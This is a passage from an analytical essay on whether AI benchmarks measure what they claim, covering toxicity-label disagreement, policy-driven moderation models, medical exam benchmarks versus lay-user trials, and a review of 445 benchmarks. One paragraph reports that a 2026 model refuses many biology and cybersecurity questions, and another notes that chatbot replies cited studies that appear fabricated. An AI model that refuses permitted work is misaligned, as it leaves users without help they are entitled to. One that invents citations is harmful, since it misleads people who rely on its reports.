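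Disagreement about toxicity is common in real data. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of comments, and their own experience of harassment affected their ratings.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured how much a tool's score depends on letting the majority of raters overrule the minority. They used 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, most with 4 to 10 raters each, and treated each rater's opinion as a separate correct answer.

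First they had to separate real differences of opinion from slips. Some raters had labelled the same comment twice. If a rater gives a label other than their usual one with probability p, their two labels will differ with probability

r = 2p(1 − p)

For comments that 55 to 60 per cent of raters called toxic, r was 0.291, which makes p about 0.176. If six out of ten raters call a comment toxic, the share who really hold that opinion is then

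(0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65

Slips make opinion look more evenly divided than it is, so the correction changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35.

The researchers then scored a typical toxicity model by its ROC AUC. ROC AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.973 against the majority labels and 0.726 against the individual opinions.

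A better model wouldn't have helped much. An imaginary tool that always gave the majority label scored only 0.734. A tool that scored each comment by the share of raters who object would do better on this measure, so 0.734 isn't a strict limit. The imaginary tool's score also depends on how slips are estimated, and another method raised it to 0.806.

The same imaginary tool had a recall of 0.494, so it found slightly less than half of what individual raters considered toxic. The objections it missed were to comments that most raters had accepted.

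Gordon and colleagues repeated the calculation for other tasks, using accuracy as the score. A tool that always agreed with the majority would match 62.6 per cent of individual judgements about whether news articles were credible, and 79.5 per cent about how adult a web page was. But it would match 91.1 per cent of judgements about everyday objects in photos, and 99.7 per cent about which sense of a word a sentence uses. Majority labels are a good summary when people mostly agree, as they do in the last two tasks.

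### One decision for each message

A website still has to keep a comment or remove it, even if its readers disagree. Gordon and colleagues accept this, and their score measures how many people would agree with each decision. The fewest raters object when the website follows the majority. Their lower scores mean that many people will disagree with some decisions, not that platforms should stop making a single decision on each comment.

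If the raters' job was to apply a written rule, an outvoted rater may have misread it, and counting that rater's answer as correct would make the gold standard worse. The adjusted score is more useful to a website that wants to know how its users will react than to one that wants to check whether software follows its policy.

Detailed guidelines can also remove some disagreements before anyone votes. In the town forum example, if the guidelines listed "the blue-badge brigade" as a taunt, the other eight raters would probably mark those posts, and the majority label would then be right. But whoever wrote the guidelines would have to know the phrase. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one view to enforce can leave out marginalised people if they have no part in the process.

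Gordon and colleagues are less hopeful about guidelines. They expect much of the disagreement about harassment and similar questions to persist, and cite a study in which a definition of hate speech barely improved agreement. A short definition also barely helped Röttger's control group, while the detailed guidelines worked much better. Detailed guidelines can therefore make raters more consistent, but users who dislike the rules will still object to the resulting decisions.

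The forum could also decide whose opinions count. It might remove any post about disability that both wheelchair users find demeaning, regardless of how the other eight raters vote. Röttger and colleagues describe a method called jury learning, in which software predicts how a chosen group of raters would judge a message. The forum would still make one decision per post, but it would have to choose the jury openly.

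### Models that read the policy

Moderation software used to learn a rule from thousands of labelled messages. A language model can instead read the written policy along with each message. OpenAI released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this approach "bring-your-own-policy" because users supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds. They can then change a rule by editing the policy, without collecting new labels for training.

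Testing gpt-oss-safeguard still requires labels. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the model had to apply several policies to each message, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold labels for all of them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger version got 46.3 per cent right, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5. These scores look low partly because the measure is strict. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would get all seven right only 48 per cent of the time. Maginative also reports that software trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

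*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers labelled each post using Bluesky's categories, and a third settled disagreements. The models then labelled the same posts after being given different amounts of the policy.

Like Röttger's raters, the models needed more than a short definition. The models flagged far too many posts when given only the names and short descriptions of the categories. Detailed enforcement rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised the F1 score by up to 25 per cent.

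The researchers judged about 27 of 1,000 randomly chosen posts unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system found about three of them and raised no false alarms. Google's Gemini 3.5 found about 18 but also flagged about 15 acceptable posts. Gemini had a much higher F1, 0.60 compared with 0.22, but a platform that mainly wants to avoid putting warning labels on innocent posts might still prefer Bluesky's system. With so few unsafe posts, small differences between the models mean little.

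The same study shows that a safety tool can perform poorly when used for a job it wasn't trained to do. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to check requests to AI models and their answers against a fixed list of harms. On the random Bluesky posts, it had an F1 of 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. With its own list, Llama Guard also flagged 15 per cent of posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities, although the researchers considered none of these posts unsafe.

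### A gold standard for changing rules

A model that is given a policy should be judged against labels from people who applied the same policy. This is hard because platforms often don't publish all the rules their moderators follow. Bluesky doesn't disclose the rules for its human moderators, so Majumdar and colleagues gave the models the rules of Hive, a service that handles some of Bluesky's labels automatically. No professional moderators labelled the posts. The gold labels therefore reflect how the researchers understood Bluesky's policy, which may differ from how Bluesky enforces it.

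The researchers' labels agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.813. But when two of the researchers judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second task had more possible answers and included only disputed posts. Still, disputed posts determine which of two good models scores higher, and their gold answers are the least certain.

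A model meant to follow any policy needs to be tested on more than one. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 scores for one model under five custom policies, ranging from 0.72 for a game to 1.00 for language learning. When the model reasoned before answering, its score for the game rose to 0.83, but its score for a film fell from 0.86 to 0.73. A film company that saw only the average score would not know to leave reasoning off.

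A good test would also repeat messages under policies that require different answers. A detailed description of a stabbing might be acceptable on a site for crime writers but not in a reading app for children. If every message appeared once under a policy that allows it and once under one that forbids it, a model that ignored the policy would get exactly half the answers right.

A gold standard also has to contain the same kind of information as the answers it is used to check. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a model gives a separate verdict for each policy on a list, and in *LPG* (2026) it has to name the policy items that a message violates. Raters usually record only their final label, so nobody can tell later which guideline they applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes storing the guideline along with the label. Asking for reasons needn't affect the verdicts, since Balagopalan and colleagues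 found no significant difference between raters who gave their reasons before the verdict and those who gave them afterwards.

These records would also help when a platform changes its rules. If it relaxes its ban on swearing, it can look up the messages that raters marked under that rule and have people label them again. A stricter rule takes more work, because the messages it newly forbids are among those marked acceptable, which have no rule recorded against them.

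## Medical examination questions and advice to patients

Doctors rarely disagree about the right answer to a medical examination question, unlike people judging whether a joke is hateful. Their agreement makes licensing examinations an attractive source of gold answers for medical chatbots. But examiners wrote the questions to test future doctors, and many people who now ask chatbots about their health have no medical training.

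### What an examination question supplies

In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. In 60 per cent of them, researchers tested models on public benchmarks made from medical examinations, most often MedQA.

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from medical examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions from real and mock exams, each with four options and one right answer. In one question, a 27-year-old man has had pain when urinating for three days. The text gives his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the results of a physical examination, and three urine tests. The options are chlamydia, which is the right answer,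 lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

The man had unprotected sex on a recent trip, an important clue that he "admits" only when someone asks about travel. A doctor has therefore already thought of the right question and got an honest answer, so the model only has to interpret the findings.

Jin and colleagues wanted to test programs that look up facts and combine them. They supplied 18 medical textbooks for the programs to search, and two doctors judged that these books contained enough evidence to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. To stay within copyright law, the researchers deleted one wrong option from each question, which raised the expected score from guessing to 25 per cent. The best program in 2020 scored 36.7 per cent.

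Researchers soon drew broader conclusions from such scores. One paper that used MedQA is titled *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022). Many newer models score above 90 per cent on licensing examinations, according to ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*.

### What changes when a layperson asks

| | Examination question | Layperson asking a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
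| Facts about the case | Everything needed for the answer, often with test results | Whatever the person thinks to mention |
| Who selects the facts | An examiner who knows the answer | Someone who doesn't know which facts matter |
| Wording | Medical terms and measurements | Everyday language |
| Possible answers | Four, one of them right | Any illness, several at once, or none |
| Result | A letter from A to D | A decision to rest, see a doctor or call an ambulance |

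The man with painful urination could tell a chatbot about the pain, but not that his urine contains white blood cells. He might also leave out the trip, because he doesn't see the connection or because he is embarrassed. The chatbot would then have to ask about it, and the examination doesn't test whether it would.

Many people use chatbots at this stage. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for advice to patients, cites a survey in which 41 per cent of those who got health information from AI said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

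### A trial with 1,298 people

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches its user. They released the study as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean also led *Measuring what Matters*, the separate review of benchmarks.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports the results of the trial, which had 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom and used ten medical scenarios. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* mentions scenarios about a headache after a night of drinking, a new mother who feels exhausted, and gallstones. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.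 Participants had to say what the medical problem might be and what to do about it, such as phoning their doctor or calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. They did worse at naming the condition, which the control group managed more than 40 per cent of the time. The difference was statistically significant, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

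Even when given the whole scenario, the models recommended the wrong course of action in over 40 per cent of cases (first row). Recognising gallstones is a different skill from judging how soon someone with gallstones needs a doctor, and an examination that mostly asks for the diagnosis provides little evidence of the second skill.

### Where the conversations failed

The researchers read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give facts a few at a time, and that partial or irrelevant information easily distracts a chatbot. Some participants got the right diagnosis from the chatbot and ignored it.

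Two participants were given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain called a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate help. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and that they should rest in a dark room. Mahdi says nobody knows why the change of wording had such an effect, but the second participant left out the sudden start, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed that an examiner would have included.

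The researchers concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict these problems. In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. It is probably more worrying that the simulations failed than that the examinations did, because developers use simulated patients to find out how a conversation will go. A simulated patient can use everyday language and still report its symptoms too well.

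The trial was also artificial, because the participants weren't ill and worked from written scenarios. A person with a real headache can notice whether it came on suddenly without having to remember that detail from a text. Real patients might therefore describe their symptoms better, or worse if they are frightened or in pain. The control group used the same scenarios, so the comparison with ordinary searching is fair, but the exact percentages may not apply to real patients.

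### Newer models and other trials

The three models were among the best available in late 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. More medical knowledge would hardly have helped in these ten scenarios, since the models already identified the conditions 94.9 per cent of the time. A newer model could still do better if it asked the right follow-up questions or gave clearer advice.

*CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study of a newer product, ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies, and too urgent in 64.8 per cent of cases that people could have treated at home. The study used written cases, so omissions by patients are unlikely to explain these errors. If 100 people asked for advice, of whom 5 had an emergency and 60 needed only home care, at those rates two or three of the emergencies would get advice to wait, and 39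 people would go to a doctor unnecessarily.

Researchers in Wuhan have run a larger trial with laypeople, using the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The registry entry, copied by Syfrah (2025), gives a target of 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but no results. Each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed the illness and how urgent it was, then answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing the two answers can show whether the tool changed a right answer into a wrong one.

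One exclusion rule in that trial may favour the chatbot. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. The search group therefore kept some hasty users of the kind removed from the DeepSeek group. The results also leave out people who answered "don't know", although a chatbot has failed if its user still doesn't know the answer.

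A Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched every conversation, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The doctors never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging for a chatbot that prepares a patient's visit under supervision, but it is weaker evidence for one that people use alone, partly because the study had no comparison group. The sample was also small, so even if 3 per cent of such conversations needed stopping, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none.

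### HealthBench and the quality of a reply

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses conversations instead of examination questions. The model reads a conversation and writes the next reply. Doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, with points for good features and deductions for bad ones, and a second language model scores the reply against the list.

score = points earned / highest possible points

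Suppose someone writes that they have a terrible headache and a stiff neck. The doctors might award 10 points for sending the person to hospital, 6 for asking whether the pain started suddenly and 4 for plain language, and deduct 8 for calling it a migraine. A plainly worded reply that sends the person to hospital scores 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. A plainly worded reply that only asks whether the pain started suddenly scores 50 per cent, even if the model would have given the right advice one message later.

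HealthBench therefore comes closer than MedQA to testing how well a model advises patients, because the wording of the advice counts and the model has no options to choose from. But the earlier messages are fixed, so the score can't show whether the model would have got the important facts out of a real person, or whether that person would have followed the advice.

HealthBench also mixes questions from patients and clinicians. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) used about 100 HealthBench conversations on bone, joint and muscle problems. One asks for the best surgical approach, and another asks for evidence comparing three ways of guiding an injection. These questions suit a tool for clinicians, and a good answer needs real references. A reviewer noted that some replies cited recent studies that "appear fabricated". Someone choosing a chatbot for patients would do better to look at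 scores on patients' questions alone, since the overall average also includes clinicians' questions.

### A system that questions the patient and orders tests

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a program that makes a language model play a panel of five doctors, has to find out the facts for itself. One doctor keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work.

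*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. A doctor or an AI system first sees two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions and order tests before giving a single diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. If someone orders a test that isn't in the published case, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant.

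Each visit costs $300, and test prices are based on a large American health system's list. The table gives the average cost per case.

| | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 and the cheaper version of MAI-DxO are almost equally accurate, but the costs show that o3 reaches that accuracy by ordering far more tests. An examination would never reveal this because it supplies the test results for free.

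In October 2026, Microsoft presented newer results for a system that again simulates a panel of experts. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

These results are strong evidence that an AI system can work as a diagnostic agent, choosing questions and tests when someone reliable carries them out. They don't cover the patient's side of the conversation. In the 2025 version, the Gatekeeper replies in clinical language like that of a medical record, and it never forgets a symptom or plays one down. GPT-4o did more than twice as well as the physicians in these exercises, yet it was one of the three models in the Oxford trial, where people did no better with a chatbot than without one.

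Editors publish cases with instructive diagnoses, so the journal cases also leave out a family doctor's most common task, recognising that a patient has nothing serious. A system that always suspects a rare disease would lose few points on such cases, but in an ordinary practice it would frighten many healthy people.

### Doctors who use a model

A tool for clinicians has a trained user who knows which facts matter and can order tests, which removes some of the difficulties in the Oxford trial. But a doctor with a good model may still do worse than the model by itself.

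*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, from 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In the third, from 2026, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Doctors with AI didn't clearly beat the AI alone in either of the later trials. Doctors, too, can fail to use some of the useful information a model can provide, though they seem to miss less of it than laypeople do.

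Physicians can also trust a model too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. The invitation didn't mention that some of the model's answers or references would be wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led some to accept its mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites another study in which a model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

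A developer of a clinician's aid would therefore want to know how easily a doctor can spot the model's errors. Two models with the same MedQA score may differ a good deal in this if one makes obvious errors and the other makes persuasive ones.

### Checking MedQA against hospital records

Alaa and colleagues argue that researchers should test medical benchmarks for construct validity before using them to evaluate models. A licensing examination checks that a person has the basic knowledge needed to start practising, and decades of experience with human candidates support that interpretation of the score. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, which may pass for other reasons.

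They also tried such a check. For each MedQA question, they searched a large university hospital's records for ten patients whose doctors had written the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, in the assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the matching patients.

| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases matched to questions it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
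| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but the rank correlation for this table is −0.04, practically zero. GPT-4 scored lower because it often gave no answer on the hospital notes, but leaving it out raises the rank correlation to only 0.12. With so few models, chance alone can produce a rank correlation of more than 0.7 in either direction, so the table can't rule out a real relationship.

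The last column is more favourable to MedQA than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They compare it with the column before it and see little improvement. But the overall figure includes those same patients, so it is fairer to compare the last column with the patients matched to questions the model got wrong. JSL MedLlama answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly and was right about 49 per cent of the matching patients. Since every question has ten patients, its accuracy on the others must have been about

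(0.37 − 0.61 × 0.49) / 0.39 = 0.18

A correct examination answer was a useful sign that this model knew the topic. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 0.26, only slightly below the 0.29 in the table. MedQA may therefore help a developer find gaps in one model's knowledge, even if the total score is a poor guide to which model is best.

Alaa and colleagues offer several explanations for the drop. MedQA provides answer options, and all the models did worse when there were more of them. Its questions focus on diagnosis more often than the hospital notes do, and they contain far fewer medical concepts because an examiner leaves out what isn't needed. The matching was also rough, since two patients with the same final diagnosis may have very little else in common.

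One proposal is for hospitals to routinely run a public benchmark and their own cases on the same models and publish only how closely the two sets of results agreed, so patients' records would never leave the building. Developers could then choose benchmarks whose results had matched those from hospitals like the ones they sell to. The scheme would suit tools for clinicians better than tools that advise patients, because hospital notes, like exam questions, are written by professionals who know which facts to record.

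Some researchers would rather replace fixed benchmarks with simulated conversations, or measure how models affect doctors' decisions. Alaa and colleagues reply that a simulation is also a constructed test and needs checking in the same way. The Oxford trial supports them on this point. They add that anyone can run a benchmark, but few researchers can get a model into a working hospital.

### Examination scores as a minimum requirement

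A defender of examinations could accept all this and still use them to screen out weak models. A chatbot that doesn't know the signs of a brain haemorrhage can't warn anyone about one, however well it converses. Examinations are also quick and cheap to run, and medical schools use them for much the same purpose.

The hospital figures give this argument some support, since Orpomed came last on both measures. But Llama 3, the next-lowest model on MedQA, was the best on the hospital cases. A hospital that rejected every model with a MedQA score under 0.55 would have excluded both the worst and the best of the seven. Among the six models other than Orpomed, rho is −0.67, so higher examination scores went, if anything, with worse results on the hospital cases.

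A lower threshold would be safer because it would reject only models that clearly lack basic knowledge. Few of the leading models would fail it, since so many now score above 90 per cent. It could still be useful to a clinic that wants to run a small model on its own computers, because small models' scores vary more and some may lack basic knowledge, such as what a stiff neck can mean.

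## A review of 445 language-model benchmarks

The seven cases so far could be exceptions. To find out how builders usually work, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on subjects from reasoning to code. They checked how well each builder had linked the test to the quality it was supposed to measure, and found weaknesses in nearly all the benchmarks.

### How the review worked

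Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then discarded papers that weren't about what language models can do, had no benchmark of their own, or had a benchmark that needed sound or video. Twenty-nine experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

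One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. The questions followed the steps a benchmark builder takes, which are to name a quality to measure, choose tasks, score the answers and draw conclusions from the scores.

| What the experts looked for | Share of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality | 78.2% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
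| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Only items that were easy to get | 12.3% |
| Some items chosen because they were easy to get | another 27.0% |
| Scoring at least partly by exact match with the gold answer | 81.3% |
| Error margins or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The first two rows together mean that only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks have a definition that researchers widely agree on. The definition of harmlessness, for instance, is contested. 61.2 per cent of the benchmarks measure something with several parts. Working as an agent, for example, includes recognising what the user wants and producing output in the right format. A single score can't show which part went wrong.

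Writing a correct database query from a request in plain language counted as a complete real-world task, because people do that at work. Answering questions about the beliefs of characters in an invented conversation counted as a constructed task. Only constructed tasks appear in 28.5 per cent of the benchmarks.

Of the benchmarks reviewed, 42.6 per cent reused items from existing benchmarks, and 38.2 per cent took items from human examinations or other existing sources. Anyone who reuses items also adopts the choices of the people who wrote them, as researchers did when they used the search company's word list.

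The 53.4 per cent that offer evidence of validity include some weak cases. A benchmark could be counted if its builders suggested that its design captured users' aims better than earlier ones. Only 31.2 per cent compared their results with a more realistic setting, the check a buyer would care about most.

The main results don't include how many builders named an intended user or job. A clear definition doesn't make up for leaving these out. In the dental practice, "the patient needs a reply today" was a clear definition but the wrong one for the night alarm.

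### Eight recommendations applied to one benchmark

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems in words.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's builders did | What the reviewers would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the quality | Described both the problems and the "informal reasoning" they test | Assess reading and reasoning separately |
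| Measure nothing else | Gave their own model a calculator | Take arithmetic out of the scoring for every model |
| Choose representative items | Gave the question writers varied starting points and had people check the results | Ask the same question in different words |
| Admit the limits of reused data | Wrote all the questions from scratch | – |
| Prepare for leaks into training data | No safeguards | Mark the files and hold some questions back |
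| Use statistics | Used a large sample and repeated the runs | – |
| Analyse the errors | No analysis | Sort the mistakes by type |
| Justify the validity | Compared the set with earlier ones | Explain how school maths relates to logical reasoning |

Suppose one of the questions is "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls. How many are left?" The gold answer is 26. One model plans the solution correctly but calculates 12 × 8 as 98 and answers 28. Another misses the word *each* and fails to find a solution. The scorer marks both wrong, although only the second failed to understand the problem. The reviewers suggest letting models answer with an expression, here 12 × 8 − 70, which the scoring program would evaluate.

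An analysis of the errors would show how often each kind of failure occurs. If most wrong answers came from misreading, the benchmark would mainly be a reading test. Rewording the question matters because language models are sensitive to small changes in phrasing, whereas examiners rarely need to ask people the same question twice.

A builder can guard against leaks by putting a canary string in the files, an unusual run of characters that developers can search for in their training data. The builder can also hold back some questions to check later whether a model does worse on items it can't have seen. When other researchers wrote new problems like those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, so some models had probably learned from the originals.

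Statistics help to judge whether one model's small lead over another is real. If one model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a rival gets 905, the rival may be no better.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths, and that people should be more careful when they treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

Even then, the score suits some jobs better than others. A bakery counting its remaining rolls needs only the right number, but a school choosing an app to teach nine-year-olds also needs clear and correct steps. GSM8K gives full marks for a right answer even if the explanation is muddled. The checklist asks builders to justify the benchmark's relevance with real-world applications, but a builder could do that without saying which errors matter to whom.

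The advice to measure nothing else also depends on the use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, refuses many questions about biology and cybersecurity, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the company Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. A biology laboratory choosing a tool would want the refusals counted, or at least the older model's answers scored for quality. A researcher who wants to know how much biology Fable 5 has learned can't use either score, because a refused question doesn't show whether Fable 5 could have answered it.

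### How reliable the figures are

The experts' judgements were only moderately consistent. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and the average kappa was 0.524. This version of kappa assumes that guesses would be spread evenly over the possible answers, so for a yes-or-no question 0.524 corresponds to agreement on about 76 per cent of papers. Whether a definition is contested is a matter of opinion, and another team could easily get a figure several points away from 47.8 per cent. The 16.0 per cent figure for statistical tests is probably more reliable, because it is easier to see whether a paper has one.

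The selection of papers has gaps too. When the researchers checked GPT-4o mini against human decisions on 50 papers, its F1 score was 84 per cent, so some of the 1,667 papers it rejected may have been relevant. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some influential ones, and everything published after 2024. Language models now do much of their work as agents, and benchmark builders may have changed their methods since 2024.

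A small recent sample gives little reason to think that benchmarks have improved much. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report eight new reviews from October of other people's benchmarks by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to show a trend, and Epoch may have picked ones it had doubts about.

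### From claims of generality to stated claims

Benchmarks once had a clear purpose. In 1962, they were programs that buyers ran on several computers to decide which to buy. By 1976, the United States government was using mock programs for jobs such as file management and word processing when it bought computers. Raji, Bender and colleagues tell this history in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). In the 1980s, researchers adopted shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. These were also practical jobs, so people could ask whether the test resembled the job.

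Later benchmarks were said to measure much more. The GLUE paper presented its collection of language tasks as a test of "general-purpose" language understanding. ImageNet, a set of labelled photos, became a measure of progress in computer vision as a whole. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

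Raji and colleagues argue that if GLUE really tested general understanding, its builders would have derived the tasks from a theory of understanding. Builders of general benchmarks mostly use whatever tasks are easily available instead. Raji and colleagues accept that these benchmarks are useful for comparing methods. They object to calling the results general, because readers who see "language understanding" on a leaderboard will assume that it covers their own job.

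In the same year, Jacobs and Wallach made a similar point about fairness. *Measurement Without Validity* summarises them as showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than what they are named for. Suppose a school uses software to choose pupils for extra lessons. One metric could check whether the software picks the same share of girls as of boys. Another could check whether girls and boys who need help are equally likely to get it. If more boys than girls need help, software that passes one check will usually fail the other, yet a developer could publish either result as "fairness".

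In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the conclusion someone wants to draw from a score. Their main example is GPQA, a set of difficult, expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. How well the same score supports a conclusion can vary greatly with the conclusion, from strong support to almost none.

| Claim based on a GPQA score | Evidence needed |
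|---|---|
| The model can answer multiple-choice questions of this kind | The questions cover the three sciences well, and the result holds on similar tests |
| The model would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam | Models with higher GPQA scores also do better in such exams |
| The model can reason scientifically | The score agrees with other tests of reasoning and doesn't merely follow, say, memorisation |

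The middle row is the useful one for most buyers. If GPQA scores reliably predicted exam results, a university could use them for that purpose even if nobody agreed on what scientific reasoning is. The third claim needs a theory of how reasoning relates to other abilities, and Salaudeen and colleagues point out that nobody has yet developed one for AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) holds that such a theory has to come first, so researchers who want to keep saying that models "reason" have to state how reasoning is linked to other abilities and test the links.

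This stricter approach would make claims about reasoning more meaningful, but it wouldn't be enough for a buyer. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even a well-supported claim about an ability doesn't show that a benchmark result will hold in practice. A university might know that a model reasons well and that good reasoners usually pass its exams, but it would still have to check whether this pattern holds for language models, which can fail for reasons that students don't.

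Salaudeen and colleagues want people to keep using imperfect benchmarks, but for narrower claims. This is more practical than building a new test for every purpose, and it suits the common situation where one group publishes a score and another relies on it for a different purpose. Regulators are often in the second group. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act mentions benchmarks as one way to decide which models pose a systemic risk, and developers of those models have extra duties. Regulators therefore need scores that are informative about risk, but most people who build benchmarks did not design them for regulators.

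### If good models are good at everything

Most of the tools in the earlier cases did one thing, but a modern language model translates, writes code and answers medical questions. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. If that also holds for real jobs, a buyer can pick the model with the best overall score without worrying about what use each benchmark's builder had in mind.

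There is good evidence for part of this. Salaudeen and colleagues cite studies in which training improvements that raised scores on several benchmarks also tended to raise performance on new tasks. Word2vec outperformed its rivals on all three word lists, whatever the lists measured.

Researchers have also tried to find out how much the scores have in common. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by the second author of the 445-benchmark review, describes two approaches. Some social scientists used factor analysis, which psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. In its simplest form, it gives each model a single level of general ability:

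score on a benchmark = average score + benchmark's weight × model's general level + remainder

If the remainders are small, one number per model predicts nearly all of that model's scores. Computer scientists instead compressed many benchmark scores into a few numbers and used these to predict results on new tasks.

Kearns found that the results of both methods mostly reflect the size of the model, the number of values the developer adjusts in training. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on different tasks rise together even if the abilities behind them are largely unrelated. Four invented models show how this works.

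| Model | Size | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | 42 | 38 |
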